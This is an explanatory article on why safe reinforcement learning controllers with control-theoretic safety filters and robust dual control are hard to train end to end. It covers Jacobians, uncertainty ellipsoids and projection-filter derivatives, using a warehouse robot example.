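# Why safe reinforcement learning is hard to train end to end

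## What do end-to-end training and a safety guarantee each require?

Safe reinforcement learning trains controllers for robots, vehicles, power grids and other physical systems by trial and error while keeping those systems within stated limits. It combines neural networks from machine learning, which improve with data, and proofs from control theory about how a system will behave under a given controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial, compares families of methods by the guarantees they offer. It lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from interaction without a model of the system, as "none intrinsic". Methods with stronger guarantees start from more knowledge, such as a structure for the dynamics and a bound on the error of whatever they estimate from data.

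A system that passes a neural network's output through a safety mechanism from control theory is hard to train end to end, for reasons that are easy to confuse with one another. End-to-end training adjusts all the parameters of a multi-part system using gradients of a single final task loss, which measures how badly the system did its job. It is attractive because engineers don't have to decide in advance what each part should pass to the next.

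### Rewards, policies and two kinds of gradient

At every time step the system is in some state $x$, such as the position and speed of a wheeled warehouse robot. A policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, maps the state to an action $u$, such as a motor command. The system then moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor $\gamma$. Training searches for the parameters with the highest expected return $J(\theta)$. Most modern algorithms for continuous actions also train a second network, the critic $q(x,u)$, which estimates the return that follows when the system takes action $u$ in state $x$.

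To improve the policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to change $\theta$. It can estimate that gradient from samples. The policy picks actions with some randomness, and the update makes the actions that turned out well more probable:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,q(x,u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\,\right]$$

The only derivative on the right-hand side is that of the policy, so the robot, the floor and the reward can all be black boxes. However, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, describe the standard estimator of this kind as correct on average but so variable that learning can need far more samples.

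The alternative is a differentiable simulator, a program that computes the physics together with its derivatives. The algorithm then sends the gradient backwards through the simulation step by step, a procedure known as backpropagation. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the result, with $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, as

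$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial x_t}\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial u_t}\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

The parameters $\theta$ affect each reward through the current action and through every state that earlier actions led to. This gradient is often much less noisy, so training can require fewer interactions. But every operation between $\theta$ and the reward must have a usable derivative, and over long trajectories the repeated multiplication can make the gradient vanish or explode.

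*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how a jump can make backpropagation return a badly wrong gradient. The reward is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and the action has random noise added to it. Moving towards the threshold raises the average reward, so the true gradient is positive. But the step is flat on both sides, so the derivative at every sample is zero and backpropagation returns zero. The variance across samples is also zero, so it doesn't reveal the error. The sampled estimator gives the right answer. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On differentiable robotics tasks, Onoda and colleagues obtained strong results by mixing the two kinds of gradient according to their variance at each time step, without looking for jumps.

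Many actor-critic algorithms (the actor is the policy) differentiate the critic instead of the simulator. The critic is a neural network, so it has a derivative with respect to the action. The policy update multiplies $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)$ by this derivative, $\nabla_u q(x,u)$.

### One chain from camera to task loss

Give the warehouse robot a camera. A perception network with parameters $\theta$ turns the image into a vector $z$ that describes the scene, and a controller turns $z$ into a proposed action $u$. A safety filter, a mechanism that replaces an unsafe proposed action by a safe one before the robot executes it, outputs $\tilde u$. The robot executes $\tilde u$ and reaches the state $x'$. The task loss $\ell$ is, say, the remaining distance to the delivery point. To keep the algebra short, suppose that the filter reads position and speed from separate sensors, so that the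 camera influences the motion only through $u$. For a single step the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'}}_{\text{task loss}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial x'}{\partial\tilde u}}_{\text{robot}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial\tilde u}{\partial u}}_{\text{safety filter}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial u}{\partial z}}_{\text{controller}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{perception}}$$

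Each factor is a Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of a mapping's outputs with respect to its inputs. From left to right, the factors go from the loss back towards the camera. A differentiable layer is a component that returns both an output and the derivative of that output with respect to its inputs and parameters. Backpropagation requires every component in the chain to be a differentiable layer.

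Because the factors multiply, one bad factor spoils everything upstream of it. If the filter has no derivative, neither the controller nor the perception network receives any update from the task loss, however well engineers have built the rest. A factor can also exist and be singular, which means that it maps some non-zero changes to zero. Let the action consist of a forward speed and a turning rate, and suppose that the controller proposes 3 metres per second where the filter allows 2. The filter holds the speed at 2 and leaves the turning rate alone, so around this point its Jacobian is

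$$\frac{\partial\tilde u}{\partial u}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter's Jacobian multiplies the gradient for forward speed by zero here, so at this step all the weights of the controller and the perception network are updated only through the turning rate. Earlier layers cannot restore the lost part of the gradient, because the rank of a product of matrices never exceeds the lowest rank among its factors. In a real trajectory, the filter acts at every step, and its Jacobian enters the product each time.

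Whether the filter's Jacobian appears in the policy gradient depends on which action the critic scores. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two places to put the filter. When the filter is part of the policy, the critic scores the executed action $\tilde u$, and the gradient must pass through the filter to reach the controller. Treating the filter as part of the unknown environment removes its Jacobian from the gradient, because the critic then scores the proposed action $u$, but the critic has to approximate the filter's effect from data.

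### Soft constraints and hard guarantees

The word "safe" covers promises of very different strength. A common soft constraint assigns a cost $c$ to undesirable events and limits the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\right]\le d$$

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, there is no discounting, and the budget $d$ is 0.1. A policy that crashes in one run out of ten satisfies this constraint. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, stress that this limit is weaker than requiring $g(x_t,u_t)\le 0$ at every time step. The limit also differs from a chance constraint, which bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe states.

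Soft constraints, including plain penalties in the reward, suit end-to-end training well because they leave the chain of Jacobians unchanged. But as Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the policy learns to be safe by experiencing violations during training, and some machines cannot tolerate even one.

A hard guarantee is a proof that the system never violates a constraint, given stated assumptions about the system. Such a proof needs a model to predict where each action leads. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey, states that provable methods are inapplicable where no safety model is available. Because no model is exact, the proof also needs an uncertainty set, which is the set of system models that a robust controller must handle. This set is usually built from data. If the real system lies outside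 it, the proof does not apply.

The proof must also cover later times, because an action can violate no constraint now and still make a later failure unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as fundamental to safety-critical control. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is still at full speed 1.9 metres from a shelf, it has hit nothing yet but can no longer avoid the shelf by braking. The safe action set in a given state therefore contains only actions after which the system can still meet the constraints at all later times, and it excludes full speed well before the robot reaches the shelf. Uncertainty increases the distance needed. If a dusty floor can reduce braking to 0.8 metres per second every second, the uncertainty set must include that case, and the robot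 must start braking 2.5 metres from the shelf even when the floor is clean.

The remaining option is to run a solver or verifier at every step to find a safe action or check a proposed one. Walter and colleagues do this by enclosing all the states that the robot might reach after an action and requiring the whole enclosure to lie inside the safe states. They represent the enclosure and the safe states as zonotopes, which are symmetric convex shapes that take little memory to store. Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, and no fast general algorithm is known for such problems. They therefore use a stricter test that involves only linear constraints. It can reject a safe action, but it never admits an unsafe one.

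Control theory offers several ways to keep a system safe. Cao and colleagues divide a safety filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when to intervene. The most common filter for continuous actions is projection, which picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. In robust control, the controller is designed for the worst model in the uncertainty set. Model predictive control optimises a sequence of actions over the next several steps under the constraints, executes the first action, and then solves the problem again from the new state. *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists predictive control and control barrier functions among the foundations for a safety filter.

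A control barrier function $h$ is a function of the state, non-negative where the system is safe, whose permitted rate of decrease limits the allowed actions. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, give the condition as

$$\dot h(x)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Deep inside the safe region $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe as long as the condition holds. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, the condition is linear in the action too, and projection becomes a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

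Most of these results assume that the controller knows the state. Schoellig and colleagues distinguish the state from the measured output, and a camera image is a measured output. A filter that used camera images would need a proof that also covers the perception network's errors, so the warehouse robot's filter has separate sensors.

### The 2021 claim and four separate difficulties

Robust dual control learns about an uncertain system while steering it, and protects against every model in the uncertainty set. Vien and Neumann (2021) wrote in *Differentiable Robust LQR Layers* that its algorithms offer a differentiable objective for estimating the model and optimising the policy, but cannot become part of "a fully differentiable task network".

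The two halves of that statement seem to conflict, but the chain of Jacobians suggests how to reconcile them. A differentiable objective lets an algorithm tune its own controller by gradient steps. A place in the chain requires the derivative of the resulting action with respect to the input from the neighbouring network, and an algorithm can have a differentiable objective without providing that derivative. Vien and Neumann make the claim in one sentence of their related work survey, without proof, and spend the rest of the paper building a trainable layer for robust control, so it is best read as a description of the algorithms of the time. It also leaves open which of four possible obstacles prevents end-to-end training, and each has its own remedy.

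A filter that switches from the policy to a fallback controller has no derivative at the switch, because its output jumps there. Cao and colleagues note that after the switch the executed action is independent of the policy, which gets little indication of how to avoid the next intervention. With other filters, the safe action varies smoothly with the proposed one, but the solver returns only the action, not its derivative. Implicit differentiation can often supply that derivative by computing it from the optimality conditions of the problem being solved, without tracing the solver's steps.

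A correct derivative can still lose information, as the zero in the speed example did. Markgraf and colleagues call the underlying effect action aliasing. The filter maps many unsafe actions to one safe action, which makes the unsafe actions indistinguishable to the learner. For example, proposals of 3 and 30 metres per second produce the same motion and reward. A better solver would not help here, because the executed action does not change with the proposal. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment, although corrections to the training procedure could close or reverse the gap.

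End-to-end training with a barrier-function filter also takes a lot of computation, because the filter solves a quadratic program at every time step of every simulated trajectory and training has to differentiate each solution. According to Li and colleagues, the computation per step for implicit differentiation includes a term of order $(m+c)^3$, where $m$ is the number of action dimensions and $c$ is the number of constraints. They tested a group of 100 simulated quadcopters with 1,200 state dimensions in all, whereas earlier end-to-end work had typically stopped at 16. CVXPYLayers, a standard package for differentiating through optimisation problems, needed about 33 gigabytes of main memory and exceeded the 16-gigabyte limit on graphics memory. Li and colleagues completed the training with about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory by replacing a computationally intensive matrix inverse in the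 derivative with the identity matrix, which biases the gradient.

Training can also undermine the guarantee, depending on which parameters the gradient changes. If it changes only the networks in front of a fixed filter, the same proof still covers every executed action. If the filter itself is learned, the guarantee may be weaker. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts a learned filter to its observed prediction errors and claims a soft guarantee rather than a hard one. The trainable parameters of Vien and Neumann's layer include the shape of the uncertainty set. In an experiment where that shape was the only unknown, they found that the task loss could settle while the error in the learned shape grew.

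Suppose the braking power assumed in the warehouse robot's filter is trainable and the task loss is delivery time. Assuming stronger brakes shortens the calculated stopping distance, so the filter lets the robot drive faster. On a clean training floor, the gradient therefore pushes the assumed braking power from 0.8 towards 1. Deliveries speed up, but the filter now lets the robot come within 2 metres of a shelf at full speed, which is half a metre too close on a dusty floor.

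## Why does robust dual control not fit inside a trained network?

The measurements behind a robust controller's uncertainty set usually come from the same system it has to steer. Every action both moves the system and produces a measurement of how the system responds. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named the resulting problem dual control.

The warehouse robot gives a small example. Let $x$ be its sideways distance from the centre of its lane in centimetres, $u$ a steering correction and $w$ a random disturbance with variance 1. One time step later the distance is

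$$x'=ax+u+w$$

The number $a$ depends on the load, and the controller does not know its value. Without steering, the deviation shrinks by a tenth per step at $a=0.9$ and grows by half at $a=1.5$. If the robot is exactly on the centre line, $a$ multiplies zero, so the next measurement contains no information about $a$. The robot has to leave the centre line for the controller to learn $a$, although the controller's job is to keep the robot on that line.

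*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) calls the two sides of this conflict probing and caution. Probing means acting to gain information, and caution means acting conservatively while the model is uncertain. In principle, dynamic programming finds the best balance by working backwards from the final time and computing the best action for every possible situation. In dual control, a situation includes the current estimates of the system's unknown coefficients as well as its state. A linear system with three states and two inputs has 15 unknown coefficients, so a grid with ten values for each state and each estimate has $10^{18}$ points, even without recording how uncertain the estimates are.

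In Feldbaum's dual control problem, a single action serves both to learn about the system and to control it. Practical algorithms approximate the solution, often by learning the model and optimising the policy in separate stages. Vien and Neumann call this a common approach in dual control and cite Feldbaum for it, but the separation comes from the approximations rather than from his problem.

### One round of a robust dual controller

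Umenberger, Schön and colleagues (2019), in *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning*, spell out every step of such an algorithm for the system

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown, and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise with known variance $\sigma^2$. Each step adds a penalty of $x^\top Qx$ for deviation and $u^\top Ru$ for effort. If $A$ and $B$ were known, this would be the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem whose best controller multiplies the state by a fixed gain matrix $K$. The algorithm divides time into epochs and keeps one policy per epoch, $u_t=Kx_t+e_t$, where $Kx_t$ steers the system and $e_t$ is random noise with covariance $\Sigma$, added for exploration.

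After each epoch the algorithm estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ by least squares, which means that it picks the matrices with the smallest squared error in predicting $x_{t+1}$ from $x_t$ and $u_t$. The same data determine how far the true matrices could plausibly be from the estimates. With $X=[\hat A-A,\ \hat B-B]^\top$ for the error, the uncertainty set is

$$\Theta=\{(A,B): X^\top DX\preceq I\},\qquad D=\frac{1}{\sigma^2c_\delta}\sum_t\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\u_t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\u_t\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}$$

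The set $\Theta$ is the confidence ellipsoid. The constant $c_\delta$ comes from the chi-squared distribution. Every measurement adds to $D$, which shrinks the set. Umenberger and colleagues interpret the set in Bayesian terms. If all models were equally plausible before the data arrived, the true one lies in $\Theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

In the lane example only $a$ is unknown, so the ellipsoid is an interval around the estimate. At 95 per cent confidence its half-width is $1.96/\sqrt{\sum x_t^2}$. An interval from 0.9 to 1.5 requires a sum of squared deviations of about 43, and an interval a third as wide requires about 384. If the robot typically strays 1 centimetre from the centre, each step adds about 1 to the sum, so the two intervals take about 43 and 384 steps. Straying 2 centimetres reduces the 384 steps to 96, but the robot drives worse.

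The guarantee holds only with this probability. Umenberger and colleagues used $\delta=0.05$ and ten epochs in their simulations. The ten chances of failure add up to 0.5, so all ten sets contain the true model with probability at least one half. The real figure is probably much higher, because successive sets share most of their data, but guaranteeing 95 per cent for the whole run with this bound requires $\delta=0.005$.

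Next the algorithm looks for the gain with the lowest worst-case cost over $\Theta$. In the lane example, steering with $u=-kx$ gives $x'=(a-k)x+w$, so deviations die out if $a-k$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. For every $a$ from 0.9 to 1.5 to pass, $k$ must exceed $1.5-1=0.5$ and stay below $0.9+1=1.9$. Suppose that steering effort is expensive and each step costs $x^2+100u^2$. The long-run average cost is then

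$$\frac{1+100k^2}{1-(a-k)^2}$$

and the gain with the lowest worst case is about 0.84.

With matrices the calculation is harder, because $\Theta$ contains infinitely many models and the controller has to work for each of them. The cost depends on the long-run covariance $W$ of the state, which has to satisfy

$$W\succeq(A+BK)W(A+BK)^\top+B\Sigma B^\top+\sigma^2I$$

for every $(A,B)$ in $\Theta$. This condition multiplies the unknowns $K$ and $W$ together. Umenberger and colleagues remove the products by treating $WK^\top$ and $KWK^\top+\Sigma$ as variables in their own right, which they collect with $W$ in one matrix $\Xi$. A theorem by Luo, Sturm and Zhang then replaces the infinitely many conditions with a single larger matrix inequality that contains one extra number, $\lambda\ge0$. The result is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with matrix constraints that standard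 solvers can handle. Its solution gives a gain that stabilises every model in the ellipsoid, together with an upper bound on the worst-case cost.

The last decision is how much to explore, and some exploration is sometimes necessary. If $B$ is unknown too and the lane robot always steers with $u=-kx$, the data determine only the combination $a-bk$. With $k=1$, the pair $a=1.2,\ b=1$ produces the same motion as $a=1.7,\ b=1.5$, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Adding the noise $e_t$ to the steering makes it possible to tell them apart.

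To estimate the benefit of this noise, the algorithm predicts how much it will shrink later ellipsoids. Over an epoch of $T$ steps, $D$ grows by roughly $T\,\Xi/(\sigma^2c_\delta)$, and $\Xi$ is already a variable in the program. Umenberger and colleagues need two simplifications to keep the problem convex. They assume that future estimates will equal today's, because averaging over possible future data involves difficult integrals. They also fix $\lambda$ for later epochs in advance, because it would otherwise multiply the unknown $D$. The robot then runs the first policy for one epoch, adds the new data and starts again.

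In 100 simulated trials with three states and two inputs, this method had a lower total cost than a robust controller without exploration, although that controller often had a lower cost in the early epochs. It also had a lower total cost than a method that added as much random exploration as it could within the same predicted worst-case cost. Random exploration gained more information overall but still led to a higher cost, which suggests that it reduced uncertainty in parameters that mattered little for control. A test with a physical servo motor gave similar results, but it had only five trials.

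### Guarantees of the algorithms behind the claim

Vien and Neumann support their claim about robust dual control by citing several algorithms, not all of which are robust. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011), in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, build a high-probability confidence set and then act as if its most favourable model were true. They prove that after $T$ steps the regret, which is the extra cost compared with a controller that knew the system from the start, is at most of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors.

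That guarantee concerns learning speed and gives little protection while the algorithm is still learning. In the lane example, the most favourable model is $a=0.9$, for which the best gain is about 0.04. If the true value of $a$ is 1.5, the deviation grows by 46 per cent per step until the algorithm updates its set.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, design for the worst case instead. They prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the system remains stable throughout and regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. The exponent comes from a trade-off. Exploration noise of variance $s^2$ costs about $Ts^2$ over an epoch of length $T$. It leaves a model error of about $1/(s\sqrt T)$, which costs about $\sqrt T/s$ over a similar stretch of time. With $s^2=T^{-\alpha}$ the two costs are

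$$T^{1-\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$$

Both terms equal $T^{2/3}$ at $\alpha=1/3$. The theorem requires a starting controller that already stabilises the true system. The amount of exploration follows a schedule set in advance, regardless of which parameters turn out to matter for the task.

Neither regret theorem guarantees that the state stays within limits. *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Tu and colleagues, 2018) proves that state and input limits hold during learning for every disturbance up to a stated size. The method starts from rough estimates with known error bounds, tightens the limits to allow for those errors, and adds only bounded exploration noise. If its convex program has a solution, that solution certifies safety. In a simulated two-state system, tightening the state limits reduced the largest exploration noise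 the program allowed.

This method collects data first and designs the improved controller afterwards. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) objects that performance cannot improve until learning ends. It proposes an algorithm that updates its policy during a single run while satisfying the constraints.

*Robust Dual Control MPC with Guaranteed Constraint Satisfaction* (Weiss and Di Cairano, 2014) separates safety from learning most strictly. It uses model predictive control with an uncertainty set that contains all mixtures of a finite number of known linear systems and does not change as data arrive. Before the robot moves, Weiss and Di Cairano compute the largest set of states in which some action can always keep the system, whichever model in the uncertainty set is correct and whatever the disturbance. The controller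 may then choose only actions that keep the state in this set.

Suppose the lane robot must stay within 10 centimetres of the centre and disturbances never exceed 1 centimetre. At the 10-centimetre limit, a correction between $-18$ and $-6$ keeps it inside for every load. The upper bound comes from $a=1.5$ and the lower bound from $a=0.9$. Values of $a$ in between don't need checking because the next position is linear in $a$.

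A poor estimate can make this controller slow or wasteful, but not unsafe, as long as the true system stays in the fixed set. However, the safety restrictions never relax, even when the data would justify it. The learning part is also hard to compute. Weiss and Di Cairano's combined objective for steering and exploring is non-convex, and they solved it with a general-purpose solver that isn't guaranteed to converge. Cheng, Haghighat and Di Cairano (2015) later developed a version that requires solving only convex problems.

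### Where the gradient would have to pass

Suppose that an engineer puts a perception network in front of this kind of loop, uses its features $z$ as the state and measures a task loss $\ell$ at the end. One of the paths from the loss back to the network's parameters $\theta$ goes through both the controller design and the estimation:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial K}\;\frac{\partial K}{\partial(\hat A,\hat B,D)}\;\frac{\partial(\hat A,\hat B,D)}{\partial z}\;\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}$$

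The published algorithms provide neither of the two middle factors. Estimation minimises prediction error, controller design minimises worst-case cost, and neither stage passes a derivative back. Both derivatives usually exist, so they are missing because of how researchers formulated the algorithms. The least-squares estimate has an explicit formula, and implicit differentiation can give the derivative of a semidefinite program's solution as long as that solution is unique and varies smoothly.

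For linear systems and ellipsoids, the extra number $\lambda$ reduces the infinitely many models to one constraint. But if the set of models is too large, no controller can handle all of it and the program has no solution. In the lane example, this happens once the interval for $a$ is 2 wide, because no single $k$ is then less than 1 away from both ends. An untrained perception network produces poor features that are hard to predict, which can make the set very wide. The controller might therefore return neither an action nor a derivative at the start of training, when the network most needs a gradient.

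Exploration helps only later, through data that have not been collected yet. If the task loss covers a single epoch, exploration noise only raises the cost, so the gradient reduces the noise to zero. Umenberger and colleagues observe the same effect when their program optimises only the current cost. A loss that covers several epochs includes the benefit, but in each epoch its gradient has to pass from the noise to the new data, then to the new estimates and ellipsoid, and then to the next gain. The program of Umenberger and colleagues cannot provide that whole path because it holds future estimates constant. In Weiss and Di Cairano's version, a small change in the input can send the non-convex solver to a different local solution, which makes the action jump.

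The hardest mismatch is in the state. Umenberger and colleagues assume that the controller measures the state directly, both papers by Dean and co-authors assume that it observes the state exactly, and Weiss and Di Cairano assume that it measures the full state. The state in these papers is a short list of physical quantities, while a perception network may output 64 features or more. With two inputs, going from three state variables to 64 multiplies the computation needed to solve the semidefinite program by about six million, according to the complexity formula that Umenberger and colleagues give.

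The ellipsoid is also valid only if the state follows linear dynamics with noise of known variance, and a network's learned features may not. Suppose training multiplies the lane robot's single feature by ten. The sum of squares in the interval formula grows a hundredfold, so the calculated interval becomes ten times narrower, although the robot has collected no new data. The noise in the feature has also grown tenfold, so the interval is too narrow if the controller still uses a variance of 1. The engineer would have to re-estimate the noise whenever the features change, and translate the limits on the robot's position into limits on the features.

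Later research relaxes some of these assumptions. *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (Baltussen, Heemels and Katriniok, 2025) replaces the linear model with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that provides an uncertainty estimate at each point. The controller can steer towards states where that uncertainty is high, and a contingency plan ensures that it respects the constraints. The paper demonstrates this in simulation on a nonlinear system. Research on the linear case also continues, for example in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026).

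### How far the 2021 claim holds

Taken literally, Vien and Neumann's claim that these algorithms "cannot perform full end-to-end learning" is too strong. The main obstacles are missing derivatives, infeasible optimization problems, heavy computation and unsuitable features, none of which proves that a differentiable version cannot exist. Dean, Tu and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee safety without some prior knowledge of the system, but this impossibility has nothing to do with gradients.

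The claim is reasonable as a description of the complete loop in the algorithms Vien and Neumann cite, but their own layer is evidence against reading it literally. The layer uses the worst-case program of Umenberger and colleagues almost unchanged and differentiates the solution, so at least the controller-design stage can be part of a network. But it has no exploration noise and does not re-estimate the model from data between epochs, so it is robust control without the dual part.

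The claim is weakest for Weiss and Di Cairano's approach, where the safe actions depend on a set fixed before learning starts. Preserving safety therefore does not require the gradient to pass through the estimator. A network could propose an action, and a projection could move it into the safe action set.

### When the task loss sets the size of the ellipsoid

The original loop computes $\hat A$, $\hat B$ and $D$ from data, so training on the task loss has no parameters to adjust there. The layer turns them into free parameters, which makes the controller trainable. But the ellipsoid then loses its statistical meaning, because $D$ no longer reflects how much evidence there is.

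In the lane example, the data support an interval for $a$ from 0.9 to 1.5, and the robust gain is 0.84. All the training runs happen to use loads with $a$ close to 1, where this gain has an average cost of about 73. A gain of 0.2 would have an average cost of only about 14, but the controller rejects it because it is below the minimum of 0.5. If the task loss can change the interval, gradient steps can shrink it to between 0.9 and 1.1. The permitted gains then run from 0.1 to 1.9, so the controller accepts $k=0.2$, and the training cost falls by about four fifths.

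Then a robot picks up a load with $a=1.5$. Its deviation is multiplied by $1.5-0.2=1.3$ at every step, so an error of 1 centimetre grows to almost 14 centimetres in ten steps. The semidefinite program worked correctly, and its solution is stable for every model between 0.9 and 1.1. But the true model is outside that interval, even though no measurement ruled it out.

The same narrow interval would be sound if the data supported it. With an estimate of 1.0 and a sum of squared deviations of 384, the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 contains the true value with 95 per cent probability, and $k=0.2$ is a reasonable choice. With a sum of 43, the data support an interval three times as wide. An engineer can keep the protection by calculating the ellipsoid from data, with the robot's measured position as the state, and using the task loss to tune only the cost weights $Q$ and $R$. These weights change which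 gain the program returns, but every gain it returns still stabilises every model in the ellipsoid.

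## How is a gradient taken through a safety filter, and at what cost?

When a filter works by projection, a short calculation gives its Jacobian once the solver has found which limits are constraining the action. However, the Jacobian changes abruptly where a limit starts or stops constraining the action, and repeating the calculation throughout training takes a lot of compute.

### Projection as a quadratic program

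If linear inequalities describe the safe action set, projecting the proposal $u$ onto it means solving the quadratic program

$$\tilde u=\arg\min_v\ \tfrac12\|v-u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Cv\le d$$

Each row of the matrix $C$, with the matching entry of $d$, sets one limit on the action. These limits usually depend on the state. A barrier-function filter, for example, computes them from the barrier condition at each step.

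The solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for a problem with constraints:

$$\tilde u-u+C^\top\lambda=0,\qquad C\tilde u\le d,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\qquad \lambda_i\,(C\tilde u-d)_i=0$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how hard limit $i$ pushes the action back. The last condition makes it zero when the action does not touch that limit.

A limit is active if the executed action lies exactly on it. Let $C_a$, $d_a$ and $\lambda_a$ contain only the active limits. As long as a small change in $u$ leaves the same limits active, the conditions reduce to two equations, $\tilde u-u+C_a^\top\lambda_a=0$ and $C_a\tilde u=d_a$. Implicit differentiation takes the derivative of both sides, here with $C$ and $d$ held fixed:

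$$\mathrm d\tilde u+C_a^\top\,\mathrm d\lambda_a=\mathrm du,\qquad C_a\,\mathrm d\tilde u=0$$

Multiplying the first equation by $C_a$ removes $\mathrm d\tilde u$ and leaves $C_aC_a^\top\,\mathrm d\lambda_a=C_a\,\mathrm du$. Solving for $\mathrm d\lambda_a$ and substituting it back gives the Jacobian of the filter:

$$\frac{\partial\tilde u}{\partial u}=I-C_a^\top\left(C_aC_a^\top\right)^{-1}C_a$$

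This matrix deletes the part of a change that pushes against the active limits and keeps the part that slides along them.

Suppose the only limit is $u_1\le1$, so the safe action set is a half-plane. The proposal $(3,\,0.5)$ becomes $(1,\,0.5)$, with a multiplier of 2. Here $C_a=(1\;\;0)$, and the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial\tilde u}{\partial u}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

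For the proposal $(0.7,\,0.5)$, no limit is active and the Jacobian is the identity. A slanted limit such as $u_1+u_2\le1$ mixes the two components. It changes the proposal $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and raising the first component of the proposal by 0.1 changes the executed action to $(0.55,\,0.45)$. Each additional independent active limit lowers the rank of the Jacobian by one, so with two of them, no gradient passes through the filter for a two-dimensional action.

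The same equations give the derivative with respect to the limit, $\partial\tilde u/\partial d_a=C_a^\top(C_aC_a^\top)^{-1}$. In the half-plane, raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the executed $u_1$ by 0.1. Because $d$ depends on the state and the state depends on earlier actions, some gradient can reach earlier proposals even when the filter blocks the current one. If $d$ contains a trainable parameter, training on the task loss can also change the limit.

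### When the derivative exists

The derivation needs a unique solution, independent active limits and strict complementarity, which means that every active limit has a multiplier above zero.

Projection easily meets the first requirement, because a non-empty set described by linear inequalities has exactly one point closest to $u$. But if the inequalities contradict each other, the set is empty and the program has no solution. A robust controller's program also has no solution when its uncertainty set is too large.

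If the limits are linearly dependent, $C_aC_a^\top$ can't be inverted. This happens, for example, when the half-plane's limit is written twice, as $u_1\le1$ and $2u_1\le2$. The executed action and its true derivative stay the same, but the formula fails because the push can be divided between the two copies in more than one way.

Without strict complementarity, the derivative may not exist. Take the proposal $(1,\,0.5)$, which lies exactly on the boundary. The limit is active, but its multiplier is zero because the filter doesn't have to change the proposal. Lowering $u_1$ lowers the executed action by the same amount, while raising $u_1$ has no effect on it, so the left derivative is 1 and the right derivative is 0.

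A Clarke generalized derivative handles such a kink by allowing a set of answers. It takes the ordinary Jacobians at nearby points, follows them to the kink, and includes every weighted average of the limits it finds. Here the set is

$$\left\{\begin{pmatrix}s&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}:\ 0\le s\le1\right\}$$

Walter and colleagues require a safeguard to have a Clarke generalized derivative everywhere, which rules out filters whose output jumps. Projection onto a fixed convex set meets this requirement because a change in the proposed action never causes a larger change in the output.

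A policy with random noise in its actions will almost never propose an action exactly at the kink, $u_1=1$. More generally, Amos and Kolter (2017) proved in *OptNet* that the solution of a strictly convex quadratic program with independent equality constraints has an ordinary Jacobian for all problem data except a set of measure zero. But a policy that has learned to drive at the limit will propose actions on both sides of it, so its gradient will keep switching between the two Jacobians.

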